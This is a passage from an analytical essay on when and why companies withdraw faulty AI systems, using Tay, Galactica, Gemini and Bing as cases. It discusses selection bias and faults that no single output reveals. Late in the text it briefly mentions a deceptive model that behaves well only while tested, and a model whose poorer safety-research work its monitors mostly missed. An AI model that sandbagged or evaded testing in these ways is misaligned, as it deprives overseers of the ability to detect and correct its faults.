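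In the later cases, Google and Meta could remove one function and keep the rest of the product, which helped to limit their losses even though the products had huge numbers of users. This doesn't explain Tay, which Microsoft switched off completely.

The embarrassment was visible in every case, including the two in which the company kept its product. Embarrassment seems to be a good reason for a company to act quickly, but what the company does depends on what it stands to lose. Microsoft responded to the embarrassment over Bing by putting a cap on conversations and kept the service running.

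These conclusions are tentative because there are only seven cases. Five explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of those combinations. Most of the systems that few people depended on were also unimportant to their makers, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. A better test would be a product that earns a company a great deal but that few people depend on, or one that earns almost nothing but that many people depend on.

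### The systems nobody withdrew

A list of withdrawn systems is a misleading sample of faulty ones. Suppose 100 systems have serious faults, and withdrawal would be cheap for 30 and expensive for 70. Their makers withdraw 27 of the 30 and 3 of the 70. Anybody who studied only those 30 withdrawals would find that 90% were cheap, and might conclude that withdrawing an AI system is usually cheap, even though it would have been expensive for most of the faulty systems.

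These numbers are invented, but the problem affects much of what people write about Tay, Galactica and Gemini, because the three cases are famous for ending in withdrawal. Stan starts from features that companies removed and leaves open how many equally bad ones they kept. O'Brien and colleagues cite Tay and Galactica to illustrate that shutdown is "not an uncommon response" when a model goes wrong. Two examples show that companies sometimes respond this way, but nobody can say how often without counting the faulty models that companies left running.

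Adding ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot helps only a little, since people remember those two because they were prominent. A fairer study would start with a list of faults, chosen without regard to what happened next, and then record whether the maker withdrew the system, limited it or did nothing. The list could come from an incident database, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest as one source of information about deployed models. It would still omit faults that nobody noticed or reported.

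A sample of famous withdrawals would probably also miss quiet rollbacks, which may have cost even less because the company avoided the publicity. The sample could therefore make withdrawals look either cheaper or more expensive than they usually are. The expensive withdrawals that never happened are the bigger concern for anyone counting on being able to reverse a release.

### Faults that outputs do not reveal

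Tay, Galactica and Gemini provide very little evidence about faults that users can't see. Their mistakes were visible in single outputs, so the companies heard about them before many people depended on the systems. The withdrawals may have caused little disruption mainly because the faults were easy to notice.

A rare fault can escape notice for much longer. If Tay had produced a certain kind of dangerous message only once in a million outputs, the chance of one appearing among its 96,000 tweets would have been about 9%. At the same rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand such messages daily, but each would be in a separate private conversation, and many of the recipients might not realise that anything was wrong.

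Delay can greatly increase the cost of a withdrawal. Suppose a system gains 1,000 dependents a day, each of whom would lose $5,000 if it were withdrawn. Withdrawing it on the second day would cost them $10 million. If the fault took 200 days to find, withdrawing the system would cost them $1 billion. This is Collingridge's dilemma in its simplest form, and it is most serious when a fault takes months to find.

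Some harms may never look like an incident. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some effects take time to develop, such as an important industry becoming vulnerable after many of its workers have lost their jobs. No output would be wrong, so there would be nothing to screenshot. They are unsure whether limiting or withdrawing a model would be effective in such cases. They also warn that a deceptive model might detect when people were testing it and behave well until the test ended.

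OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed a model's poorer work on some safety research. Users would have been even less likely to notice, because mediocre research looks much like an honest attempt at a difficult problem. The surest way to expose such a fault is to compare the model's results on many similar tasks.

Companies do sometimes withdraw a tool because of a fault that shows only across many outputs. O'Brien and colleagues mention that OpenAI took its AI text classifier, which was meant to detect AI-written text, offline because it was not accurate enough. One wrong answer could not have established that, since every classifier makes mistakes. But the classifier was a minor tool and OpenAI lost little by withdrawing it, so the case is poor evidence of what a company would do about a similar fault in its main product.

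### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The public had never had the model, so this was not a withdrawal, but it is a useful comparison. Every term for dependents in the earlier cost formula was zero, and OpenAI risked only the revenue and market position the model might have brought.

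Few people depended on Tay or Galactica, and neither mattered much commercially, so we can't tell from them which of these factors made them easy to give up. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it belonged to the company's main line of business, and nobody outside the company depended on it. This somewhat supports the dependence argument, because it suggests that a company can give up something valuable more readily when nobody is using it yet. Customers could keep using the models they already had, and lost only an improvement they had never tried.

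One case can't settle the question, especially since companies don't have to disclose which models they decided not to release, or what doubts they set aside about the ones they released. A company can also use an unreleased model internally, and its staff may come to depend on it.

Holding a model back also requires the company to find the problem before anyone outside has used it. Collingridge thought such foresight was hopeless for a new technology, while Croy thought it was possible to some degree. OpenAI evidently had enough foresight to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. If its checks had missed the problem, the company would have had to find it after release, as more people came to rely on the model.
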